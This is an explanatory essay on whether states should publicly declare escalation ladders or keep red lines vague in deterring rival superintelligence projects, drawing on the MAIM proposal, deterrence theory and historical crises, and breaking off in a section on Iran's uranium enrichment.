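# Should states declare public AI escalation ladders or keep AI red lines ambiguous?

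## The proposal to make the AI escalation ladder clear

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect that the action will fail or leave it worse off. Nuclear powers have relied on it for decades. Since 2025, some strategists have asked how it would apply to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system first might gain overwhelming power over every other state, so the others might threaten to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. The strategists disagree about how much of that threat a government should spell out in advance.

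Suppose the US government learns that a Chinese project is perhaps a year from superintelligence. Well before learning this, it could have announced which step in the Chinese programme would bring a response and what that response would be. It could have told Beijing the same things in private. Or it could have said only that it would never accept Chinese dominance, leaving Beijing to guess the rest. China has the same choice about American projects, and must make it sooner if American companies stay ahead.

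A state's declaratory policy is what it says, publicly or to a rival, about when and how it would use force. A red line is a limit that a state says, or lets others believe, it will respond to a rival for crossing. The trigger is the rival's action that sets off the response. An escalation ladder is a list of responses ordered from mildest to most severe, and each response is a rung. A state practises strategic ambiguity when it deliberately leaves the trigger, the response or both unclear.

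### Why the authors expect sabotage

The best-known case for clarity is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

The proposal starts from the premise that a state with superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it controls the system, and undermines everyone's security if it loses control (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*). Nuclear arsenals might not protect the states left behind. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggested that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines or produce a working missile defence. Either would weaken a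 rival's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, on which nuclear deterrence depends.

The authors argue that a lead of a few months could matter this much because of the intelligence recursion, their name for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that builds one very good AI researcher and runs 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that multiplies the company's research labour 50,000 times. Labour is only one input to research, and nobody knows how much the others would limit progress, but even a small fraction of that speed-up could turn a few months' lead into one that no rival could close.

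*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that promises of good behaviour would reassure nobody. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. The paper adds that rivals have the means to interfere, because frontier datacenters are enormous and hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. If capable states have both the motive and the means to stop a bid for dominance, a state that makes one can expect to lose its project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It defines a "destabilizing AI project" as one that could give a single state dominance or escape human control.

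The acronym MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff, but under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before a rival's project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This difference in timing affects what a state should say in advance. Everyone already knows that launching a nuclear missile will bring a response, but the owners of a research programme in a commercial datacenter may not know that a rival regards it as a threat unless the rival tells them.

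This is all a prediction drawn from incentives. Hendrycks said in the March 2025 interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was yet on China's radar. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states will come to see a rival's AI training as grounds for military action. They also complain that the paper blurs a forecast that states will behave this way with a recommendation that they should. The distinction matters for declaratory policy because a public ladder warns of an existing danger if states are going to sabotage each other's projects anyway, but helps create the danger if they are not. One of the paper's defenders, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, granted that the paper could have been clearer about this but argued for both claims, saying that the means and incentive for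 sabotage already exist and that states should work to preserve their mutual vulnerability.

The paper's wording on this has changed slightly. The executive summary that Hendrycks (2025) posted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. The current version of the paper says that they "may threaten to sabotage" them, which allows for the possibility that threats alone are enough to deter these projects and no attack takes place.

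### The ladder and the reason for publishing it

The ladder has five rungs. The first is espionage, which does no damage itself but gives a state the knowledge of a rival's project that it needs to judge whether to go further. The second is covert sabotage, which the attacker hides or disguises. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in a way the victim can plainly see. The fourth is a kinetic strike, meaning a physical attack such as a missile strike on a datacenter. The fifth is broader hostilities, where the conflict spreads beyond AI to other things the rival values.

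The proposal is meant to keep states from climbing far up the escalation ladder. In the interview, Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless", saying that less hostile means would be enough to make the threat credible. The paper also recommends building datacenters far from cities, so that an attack on one would not harm a city's population.

The paper's stated reason for publishing the ladder is that each side's readiness to attack must be "common knowledge", so that neither side misreads an act of sabotage. Common knowledge means that both governments know of the threat, each knows that the other knows, and so on. If a large Chinese datacenter failed during a tense month over Taiwan, Beijing might take the failure for the start of a general war and respond accordingly. If both governments had long understood that a certain kind of AI project would bring a limited attack on that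 project, Beijing would have a less alarming explanation and a reason to believe it.

This argument is about preventing accidents and would hold even if the ladder deterred nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja add that graduated responses put pressure on a rival even if it is determined to build superintelligence whatever the threats. In their account, the rival learns from these responses how alarmed the other states are and how much further they may go. It also has to spend money protecting its project that it would otherwise have spent on research. If it keeps fortifying the project and refuses to talk, the other states learn something about its intentions.

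They make this point about expense and delay partly in reply to a serious objection from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it has little reason not to take the chance. The reply does not fully answer this objection, since a state may gladly accept expense and delay for a chance at dominance. It does show that a slower, more cautious race would count as a success under the proposal, which does not depend entirely on preventing superintelligence.

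Hendrycks and Schmidt make the point more bluntly for general readers in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time the week the paper was released. They argue that if Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence, Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. For deterrence to work, they write, the US "must make clear" that any destabilizing project by a rival "will provoke retaliation". They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond similarly if American developers get there first. An American declaration would therefore be hard to keep one-sided. The launch post accepts this and warns that rivals would sabotage a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

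Neither text, however, ties any rung of the ladder to a particular development in AI, though a reader would most expect this from a clear threat. The ladder lists only responses and their order. A foreign ministry that studied it would learn that covert sabotage comes before an overt cyberattack, but not whether a new training run, datacenter or kind of automated research would trigger either one.

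### Trigger, response and audience

The phrase "a clear escalation ladder" covers three choices that a government can make separately: how precisely to describe the trigger, how precisely to describe the response, and whether to deliver the message in public or in private. The wordings below are invented to show how much the options differ.

| Choice | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "We will act if your AI systems begin designing their successors without human researchers." | "We will not accept a bid for AI dominance." |
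| Response | "Our first step will be a cyberattack confined to that project." | "We will respond by means of our own choosing." |
| Audience | A speech by the head of government | A message through an ambassador or an intelligence service |

Any entry in one row can go with any entry in another. A government might name its trigger exactly and keep its response vague, or do the reverse, as the United States has in effect done by warning that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear reply. It might also be exact about both but tell only the rival. Whether the threat is public matters because a leader who threatens in public and then does nothing may suffer politically at home, which theorists call an audience cost. A private threat carries a smaller audience cost and leaves both sides more room to back down.

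Discussion of the paper often conflates clarity about responses with clarity about red lines. The Daily Caller News Foundation's summary, for example, described the ladders as a way to let nations "know the red lines". That is a natural reading, but a list of responses contains no red lines. The distinction matters because the paper's main argument for clarity, which is about misreading, supports clarity about the response. It gives much weaker support to a precise trigger and hardly any to a public declaration, since two governments could establish common knowledge in private.

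*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines a much more precise proposal from 2026, called "Plan A". This verified agreement between the US and China would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. If the agreement broke down, the two countries would destroy the computing capacity added since it began, partly through kill switches controlled by each side's rival. Both governments would know what was forbidden and what the consequence would be, because they would have negotiated the terms. However, Plan A needs a treaty first, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think the simpler forms of MAIM could operate without one.

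### What the authors said next

Critics immediately objected that the proposal specified no trigger. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and that a state could use salami tactics, advancing in steps too small for any one to justify a response. The authors responded immediately by naming a trigger, though whether anyone can define and monitor one well enough to defeat such tactics is a question for deterrence theory.

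Soon after publication, the lead author, Hendrycks, named a fairly specific red line in a comment beneath the critique, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He wrote that this process would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. He added that red lines can evolve, and that states can explain their concerns to each other through official talks (Track I) and unofficial talks between experts (Track II).

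That trigger no longer looks remote. *Import AI 455* put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark, 2026). Its author, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would automate the research. In July 2026 senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers signed a statement, which Clark reprinted, saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories also said that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of progress across the frontier (Fortune, 2026). A government that wants to state a position on recursion before it happens may have only a couple of years to do so.

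By September 2025, defenders of MAIM were placing less emphasis on precision. Hendrycks and Khoja write that exact lines fixed in advance are "not necessarily essential" to deterrence. They favour combining such lines with strategic ambiguity and continuing communication to shape a rival's sense of risk. They compare this to law, where courts enforce standards like "reasonable" that no statute defines exactly. The analogy is imperfect because rival states have no court to settle what a term means. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a threat to sabotage any project that reached "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) would not work, because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

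Defenders and critics of MAIM disagree less than the choice between declared ladders and ambiguous red lines implies. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM will probably fail, but their suggestions for how a government might make it work include agreement on red lines and common knowledge about escalation ladders. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a trigger that starts out vague and becomes clearer through talks, but they still want states to clarify the escalation ladder.

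If talks fail to establish red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja write, "early escalations themselves act as a message" that a state has crossed one. That state would then learn of the red line by being attacked, and would have to work out from the attack alone what it had done wrong and whether worse was coming. It could misread the attack, which is what the ladder was supposed to prevent. A state that keeps its trigger vague therefore has more reason to make sure, through some channel, that its rival can recognise a limited response.

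## What deterrence theory says about clear and vague threats

A threat to attack a rival's datacenter is hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers over a project that might have failed anyway. American strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when Washington had to convince Moscow that it would risk American cities to defend West Berlin. They and their successors suggested that leaders could make such threats more believable by wording them so clearly that backing down would hurt the leaders themselves, or by creating a danger that neither side fully controls, which does not require a clearly worded threat.

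### Public threats and audience costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compared two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. The leader can sink costs by spending in advance, such as by mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public threat that will carry an audience cost if the leader doesn't follow through. In the model's equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

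Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which audience costs, the domestic political penalties for backing down, rise as the public confrontation continues. These rising costs help each leader learn whether the other would really fight, but backing down may become too damaging for both before either finds out. Suppose Washington publicly vows to disable any Chinese project that automates AI research, and Beijing publicly vows to answer any attack on its datacenters. Making the vows public makes each more believable, but it also makes it harder for both governments to back down.

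An audience can punish a leader for breaking a threat only if it can tell that the leader broke it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, point out that if a leader warns of unspecified consequences for some ill-defined action, the public has no clear commitment to hold the leader to. This is the best theoretical reason for a precise trigger, but it applies less well to AI than to an invasion. Evidence that a foreign laboratory had automated its research would probably come from spies, and a president who preferred not to act could keep it secret or dispute what it meant, so even an exact public line on AI might not constrain a leader much.

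Snyder and Borghard also doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. They argue that leaders usually protect their freedom to back down, and that authoritarian governments do not read democratic politics the way the theory requires. If so, Chinese leaders might not see an American president's public vow as binding. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. With AI, that could be a war over a datacenter that turned out to be running an ordinary consumer service.

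### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring game theory into the study of deterrence, favoured definite threats as a general rule, although he is often cited in favour of vagueness. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) advises a state to threaten that it will act, not that it may. A government that says "may" admits that it can still choose, which encourages its rival to guess that it will choose not to act, and the guess will look right if the rival goes ahead and nothing happens.

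Schelling made an exception for threats whose outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to capsize a rowing boat and drown everyone aboard, but a passenger who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even if nobody wants it to. The threatener only has to be willing to risk disaster, which is easier to believe than a willingness to choose it. This kind of threat is also safer if it fails, because a state that has created a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably avoid war, whereas a state that has threatened certain war must fight or lose face.

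A cyberattack on a datacenter would carry this sort of risk. The damage might spread further than intended, or the victim might take the attack for the start of a larger war, and no declaration could rule out either. A state could therefore announce exactly what would trigger its response and what it would do first, and still leave something to chance in Schelling's sense, because where the fighting would end would remain uncertain.

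A vague trigger creates a different uncertainty, about whether the state will want to act. Schelling warned that keeping an enemy guessing about this can look like a bluff, particularly if the enemy advances in moderate steps. But he also thought that governments cannot fully predict their own decisions in a crisis, which may depend on who is in the room or which studies are finished. No government has had to decide whether to attack over automated research, so a government could truthfully say it was unsure. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling adds that a state without reliable trip-wires may get some of the same effect from "an occasional booby trap placed at random". A reputation for sometimes overreacting makes rivals less likely to exploit loopholes.

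### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rival's AI project has ten steps, each worth 1 to the rival. One step crosses a red line and triggers an attack that ends the project. The rival keeps its gains, including the gain from that step, but loses either 12 or 4 in the attack. For now, the rival is assumed to fully believe any threat it hears.

If the threatening state announces that the line is at step 8, either rival stops at step 7. If the state says only that the line is equally likely to be at any step from 5 to 10, the first four steps are safe. Before each later step, the rival must weigh a gain of 1 against the chance that the step brings an attack.

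| Next step | Chance that it is the line, if no attack has come yet | Expected loss if an attack costs 12 | Expected loss if an attack costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 6 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1 in 5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1 in 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

When the line is vague, the rival that would lose 12 in an attack stops at step 4, three steps earlier than if the line were announced at step 8. The rival that would lose only 4 plans to stop at step 6, because the expected loss from a seventh step cancels the gain. Two of the six possible lines are at steps 5 and 6, so this plan carries a one-in-three risk of an attack. Vagueness therefore restrains the first rival more than the announced line would, but it risks a clash with the second.

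An announced line at step 5 would work even better, because both rivals would stop at step 4 and the state would not have to attack either of them. The state therefore needs a reason not to draw the line there. Perhaps its rival knows that it would not attack so early, or perhaps the state cannot describe step 5 well enough to announce it.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the rival fully believes both threats. Suppose the rival that would lose 12 gives each threat only a one-in-three chance of being genuine. It still stops at step 7 when the line is announced, because all the danger is in the next step. The vague threat spreads the danger so thinly that each further step looks worth taking, and the rival goes on to step 10. A state whose threats are in doubt therefore has more to lose from being vague about the trigger.

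### Why a private threat can work

None of this requires the state to make its threat in public. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which the leader who receives a threat also has a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible, but it can be as effective as a fully credible public one, because the other leader can give in without being humiliated at home. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada.

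AI may be well suited to quiet concessions. A government could slow a project and blame technical problems or cite its own safety concerns. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States might use the safety explanation to avoid seeming to submit to China. But the United States would find it harder to keep such a concession secret, because private companies run its leading projects and would want to know why they had to stop. China has closer control over its companies and could probably concede more discreetly.

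### Whether AI offers a clear trigger

All of these models assume that both sides can recognise the forbidden act. David Abecassis asks whether they could in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat and the state receiving it: the threatener must be believably able to act and believably willing to, the cost must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits. The other three concern the red line:

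- The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
- The threatener can monitor the line.
- The threatener can communicate the line clearly.

Hendrycks proposed fully automated AI research as the trigger. If it is the only practical route to sudden dominance, it might meet the requirement that a rival cannot get around the line. Abecassis objects that this line comes almost as late as possible. The same systems that write ordinary software might soon afterwards produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, leaving other states very little time to notice and respond.

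Drawing the red line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible, would allow more time, but those capabilities are hard to isolate. A model that gets better at general programming will usually get better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it to. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model much more capable with further training or better software around it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

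The line is also easy to approach gradually. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term "salami tactics" back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of slicing away his opponents like salami. Schelling compares the method to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, stands up, wades a little, and is soon swimming out of sight, so the parent never gets one clear moment to object.

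Abecassis expects AI research to move in the same way, with each new model speeding up human researchers a little more than the last. Suppose AI systems led 1% of a company's research one year and 25% the next, with humans supervising. A threat against "fully autonomous" research would not have applied at any point in that period. It might not apply even at 95% if a few employees still approved the major experiments. A rival could choose a lower threshold, but it would have trouble explaining why 50% was intolerable and 45% was not, and the company being judged would produce the numbers.

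### What a rival can see

Inspections would help with this, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls the argument circular because the threat is supposed to win access to the rival's project, but without that access the threatening state cannot tell whether the rival has crossed the red line. Abecassis suggests that the state could instead threaten other assets, including ones unrelated to AI, until the rival admits inspectors. But Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail.

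Espionage may ease this circular problem without such a threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that spies can learn a good deal from companies with weak security, perhaps enough for states to enforce a crude line at first and negotiate inspections later. This works only while security stays weak. Delaney notes that someone who favours mutual sabotage should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can keep watching them. Companies will dislike this advice because they also have to guard against theft.

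In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state can misjudge a rival's progress toward superintelligence. In a false positive, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was close to superintelligence. In a false negative, they might miss a new model architecture that had brought China close. Arnold points to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior US officials said they were surprised.

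Errors like these are dangerous under any policy, but a declared line makes a false positive harder to handle. A government that has promised to act at a certain point, and believes its rival has reached it, loses credibility if it waits another month to check. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls a version of this problem the "commitment trap." A government with a vague trigger loses less by waiting, though Arnold warns that it may not want to wait, because being too late could mean permanent subordination. If each side fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

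### Chips, computing power and perplexity

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacenters. Factories and datacenters take years to build and are hard to hide, and a limit on computing power can be stated as an exact number. Such a limit would also block many harmless uses of AI, a drawback Abecassis accepts.

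Arnold gives a reason to doubt that a limit on chips would hold. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so states would have to keep lowering a limit that was safe when they set it. A threat to attack a chip factory is also harder to believe, because the state would be acting years before any danger was certain. The line at step 5 of the worked example is a limit of this kind, and it works better than the other lines if the rival believes it.

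It may also be partly too late to draw an early line, because both countries already have very large datacenters. Schelling uses "deterrence" for keeping a rival from starting something and "compellence" for making it stop or undo something. Compellence is generally harder, because the threatener has to move first and often has to keep inflicting harm until the rival gives way. A limit above existing levels of computing power would still be deterrence, but an order to dismantle datacenters would be compellence. Stopping automated research will also require compellence if states wait to object until it is running.

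Another option is to measure the models themselves. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is appealing because it is a single number. But measuring it requires running the model, which a foreign government could not do without inspecting or stealing it, and a developer facing an attack would have good reason to manipulate the result.

### How far ambiguity can make up for this

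Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks Abecassis fears. If recursion still proves too late a trigger, they expect better inspection to make earlier red lines enforceable. The timing matters a great deal to the choice between clear and vague threats, because two governments with a year could begin with a vague understanding and correct each other's mistakes as they went. In three weeks, they probably could not settle whatever they had left open.

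Delaney argues that the United States could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that China never had an obvious occasion to intervene. But Delaney also notes that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and this uncertainty still seems to restrain Russia. Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or attack if it expected American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.

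The NATO comparison supports vague AI threats less than it seems to, because AI research is harder to observe. An aircraft crossing a border shows up on radar, so both governments know it has happened, even if neither knows how NATO will respond. A laboratory that hands more of its research to AI leaves no such public trace. Vagueness about how much is too much can deter when both sides can see the act. It is less likely to work when the threatening state may not notice, because the rival can then hope to escape detection as well as punishment.

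### Sabotage that nobody recognises

Delaney agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that a state could show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and giving its rival time to negotiate. The ladder's early rungs, espionage and covert sabotage, are poorly suited to this because the rival can't learn where the limits are if it doesn't realize it has been attacked. Delaney's examples of unattributed sabotage include secretly hiring local criminals to cut a datacenter's cables, which the company might blame on vandals. Abecassis thinks developers could well notice if someone corrupted a training run, since they track a model's performance closely, but they might blame a bug and restart from an earlier saved version.

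Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who carries it out. This is reasonable if the aim is only to discourage, since a government whose projects keep failing mysteriously may decide that the race is not worth the money. But it will not learn which of its actions crossed the red line, and it may blame the wrong country.

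An attacker that publicly claims responsibility gets its message across, but it loses its deniability, puts the victim's leaders under pressure to retaliate, and may reveal how it got in. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that mobilising an army both costs money and improves the odds of winning, so it can signal resolve and prepare for war at once. Cyber weapons are harder to use for both purposes, because a victim that knows about the intrusion can start fixing the vulnerability.

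A private admission avoids some of these drawbacks. The attacker could use an intelligence channel to say that it caused the failure, name the activity it objects to and explain what would come next. The victim could still tell its public that the datacenter had suffered an accident, which would let it back down quietly, as Kurizaki describes. But the attacker would have to trust the victim not to publish the admission, and the victim would have to believe that the attack was meant to stop there.

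## The record of declared and undeclared red lines

Governments have drawn red lines around missiles, chemical weapons and uranium, some exact and some barely described. The cases below differ in how clear the trigger and the response were, whether the threat was public, and what the rival did next. The sample is small and skewed, because historians mostly study crises in which a threat failed or nearly failed, and may never record a warning that quietly worked.

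| Case | Trigger | Response | Public? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "massive retaliation", 1954 | Vague: communist aggression | Vague, with a strong hint of nuclear weapons | Yes | No open Chinese invasion of Indochina, but a French defeat there |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Fairly clear: offensive missiles | Vague | Yes | Moscow had already decided to send them |
| Iraq, 1991 | Clear: three forbidden acts | Vague | A private letter, soon published | Iraq avoided one act and committed the other two |
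| Iran's uranium, 2012 | Close to an exact quantity | An implied military strike | Yes | Iran stayed below the line at first, then passed it a decade later |
| Cyberattack on the US, since 2018 | Vague | Nuclear use possible, not promised | Yes | No state has blacked out the US power grid |

### Massive retaliation and Kahn's ladder

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would depend mainly on a capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our choosing". In a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation*, Dulles argued that aggressors who could predict the terms of a fight would choose terms that suited them, and might attack wherever they had more soldiers. Leaving the response unspecified removed that advantage. The policy was also meant to save money. In the full speech,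 which the magazine also carries, Dulles complained that security was costing over $50 billion a year.

Americans disagreed about what Dulles had threatened in his speech, which Moscow and Beijing also had to interpret. Ten weeks after the speech, Time's *The New Focus* (1954) described a "confused discussion" across the country. According to Time's *Emphasis on Capacity*, Dulles told reporters that the speech had not promised instant retaliation and that the essential thing was to have the capacity for it.

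Dulles was more definite about Indochina, where France was fighting the communist Viet Minh. He warned that if the Chinese army openly invaded, the consequences might not be confined to Indochina. China helped the Viet Minh defeat France without crossing that line. It sent weapons and advisers instead of an army, and the United States did not retaliate when the Viet Minh captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu that May. The warning may have kept the Chinese army out, or Beijing may never have meant to send it.

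The threat became harder to believe as the Soviet Union gained the ability to destroy American cities. The Kennedy administration favoured "flexible response", which NATO formally adopted in 1967. The alliance would respond to an attack at the same level if it could, escalate deliberately if it had to, and keep general nuclear war as the last resort. This was the closest NATO came to an official escalation ladder, but the alliance kept the strategy document secret and never told Moscow when it would move from one stage to the next.

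The best-known escalation ladder came from an analyst, Herman Kahn, whose 1965 book *On Escalation* set out 44 rungs between a diplomatic crisis and all-out nuclear war. In Prospect, the historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung 15. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking, not a rigid template (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). There is no well-known case of either superpower publishing its own ladder for the other to read.

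American analysts drew up nuclear escalation ladders, but the Soviet Union never accepted them. American planners assumed that Soviet commanders would respect Kahn's rungs, and Krepon (2009) writes that evidence from after the Cold War showed this to be "badly mistaken". This weakens a precedent for the AI proposal, which rests partly on the idea that nuclear rivals defined each rung to limit misunderstandings. An American AI ladder could fail in the same way if Chinese officials saw no important difference between a cyberattack on a datacenter and a missile strike on it.

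The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidents by setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing in 1971 to notify each other of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. These arrangements addressed the danger that one side would misread the other, which is the main justification for a public AI escalation ladder, without requiring either government to say what would make it attack.

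### Kennedy's warnings about Cuba

In September 1962 President Kennedy faced claims that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba for an attack on the United States. In *Statement on Cuba*, Kennedy (1962) listed what American intelligence had found: anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles, torpedo boats carrying missiles with a range of 15 miles, and about 3,500 Soviet technicians. He said there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", but that if there were, "the gravest issues would arise". Nine days later he added that the United States "would act" if Cuba gained the capacity for offensive action against it.

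Soviet officials could tell from this roughly which weapons Kennedy would tolerate. But the Soviet leadership had approved the deployment that spring, and the missiles were already on their way. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) treats this as the classic case of a believable threat that comes too late.

Kennedy had not expected to enforce the warning. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, later recalled that Kennedy drew the line where he thought the Soviets would never go. In an estimate of 19 September, American intelligence analysts still thought it unlikely that Moscow would put nuclear weapons in Cuba, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*.

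Historians disagree about whether an earlier warning would have worked. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue that American threats and missile deployments helped provoke Khrushchev into sending missiles to Cuba. On their account, an earlier threat might have made matters worse. If they are wrong, the case favours drawing lines early, before a rival has committed money and prestige to a project.

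After American aircraft photographed the missiles, Kennedy felt trapped. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told advisers in a discussion that Sagan quotes. Because he had said otherwise, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. In his 22 October speech, which The History Place reproduces, he accused Moscow of defying both September warnings.

Kennedy had never specified how he would respond, though. His aides had drafted a speech announcing an air attack, but he ordered a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. The crisis ended with a bargain whose most awkward term, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, stayed secret. Kennedy still had to act, but his vagueness about the response let him begin with something less than war.

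Kennedy gave up some of that freedom in the same October speech when he said that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere would bring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Sagan points out that this clear threat may have made a deliberate launch less likely, but that it also added to the pressure for all-out nuclear war if someone fired a missile by accident or American radar gave a false warning.

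### Vague nuclear threats against Iraq

In January 1991, days before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. In it, Bush warned Iraq against the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and terrorism against coalition members. He wrote that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for any of these, and that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response".

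In the meeting, Baker explicitly threatened to remove the Iraqi regime if it used chemical or biological weapons. He also deliberately left the impression that the United States might use nuclear weapons, which Bush had privately ruled out the month before. Baker later called this policy "calculated ambiguity". According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Bush's decision apparently never reached the Pentagon or the commanders planning the war.

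Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. Its former head of military intelligence later said that Saddam had been certain of nuclear retaliation, and many American officials came to regard the episode as proof that the ambiguity had worked. Sagan doubts this, because Iraqi officials had reason to present their country as the victim of a nuclear threat, and saying that they had spared their people a holocaust was less embarrassing than saying that their leaders had feared for their own lives. Iraq also did two of the three things that Bush had forbidden, setting fire to Kuwait's oil fields and ordering terrorist attacks, and the United States did not remove Saddam for either.

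Bush had threatened the same unspecified punishment for acts as different as burning an oil well and spreading anthrax. Baghdad may reasonably have guessed that he would respond to them differently. A graduated list of responses could have given it a better idea of what to expect for each act, which is an argument for a public AI ladder.

Sagan's broader argument concerns the commitment trap, in which making a threat gives a leader a reason to retaliate. Sagan thinks keeping the threat vague does not avoid the trap, as it is meant to, because a threat can frighten a rival only to the extent that the rival expects the leader to feel bound by it. Any hint of nuclear use that strengthens deterrence therefore also raises the chance that the state will have to carry out the threat.

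Governments also find it hard to stay vague. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, hinted that the rules would change if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction. Another general promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted making it up. In 1996 a Pentagon official said that a nuclear bomb would be the "weapon of choice" against a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya, and the uproar forced the Pentagon to deny that it was considering using one. A vague policy on AI would have to survive similar remarks from presidents, generals and intelligence officials.

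American leaders revealed in their memoirs that the nuclear hint to Iraq had been a bluff. Sagan expects their successors to feel pressure to be more explicit next time, because a rival who has read the memoirs may not believe another hint.

### The line on Iran's uranium

The closest parallel to a red line on AI research is Israel's line on uranium enrichment, the process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Like automated AI research, enrichment has peaceful uses and advances by degrees. Most power reactors need a share of about 3 to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. A state that has reached 20% has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, although it can also use 20% uranium in research reactors.

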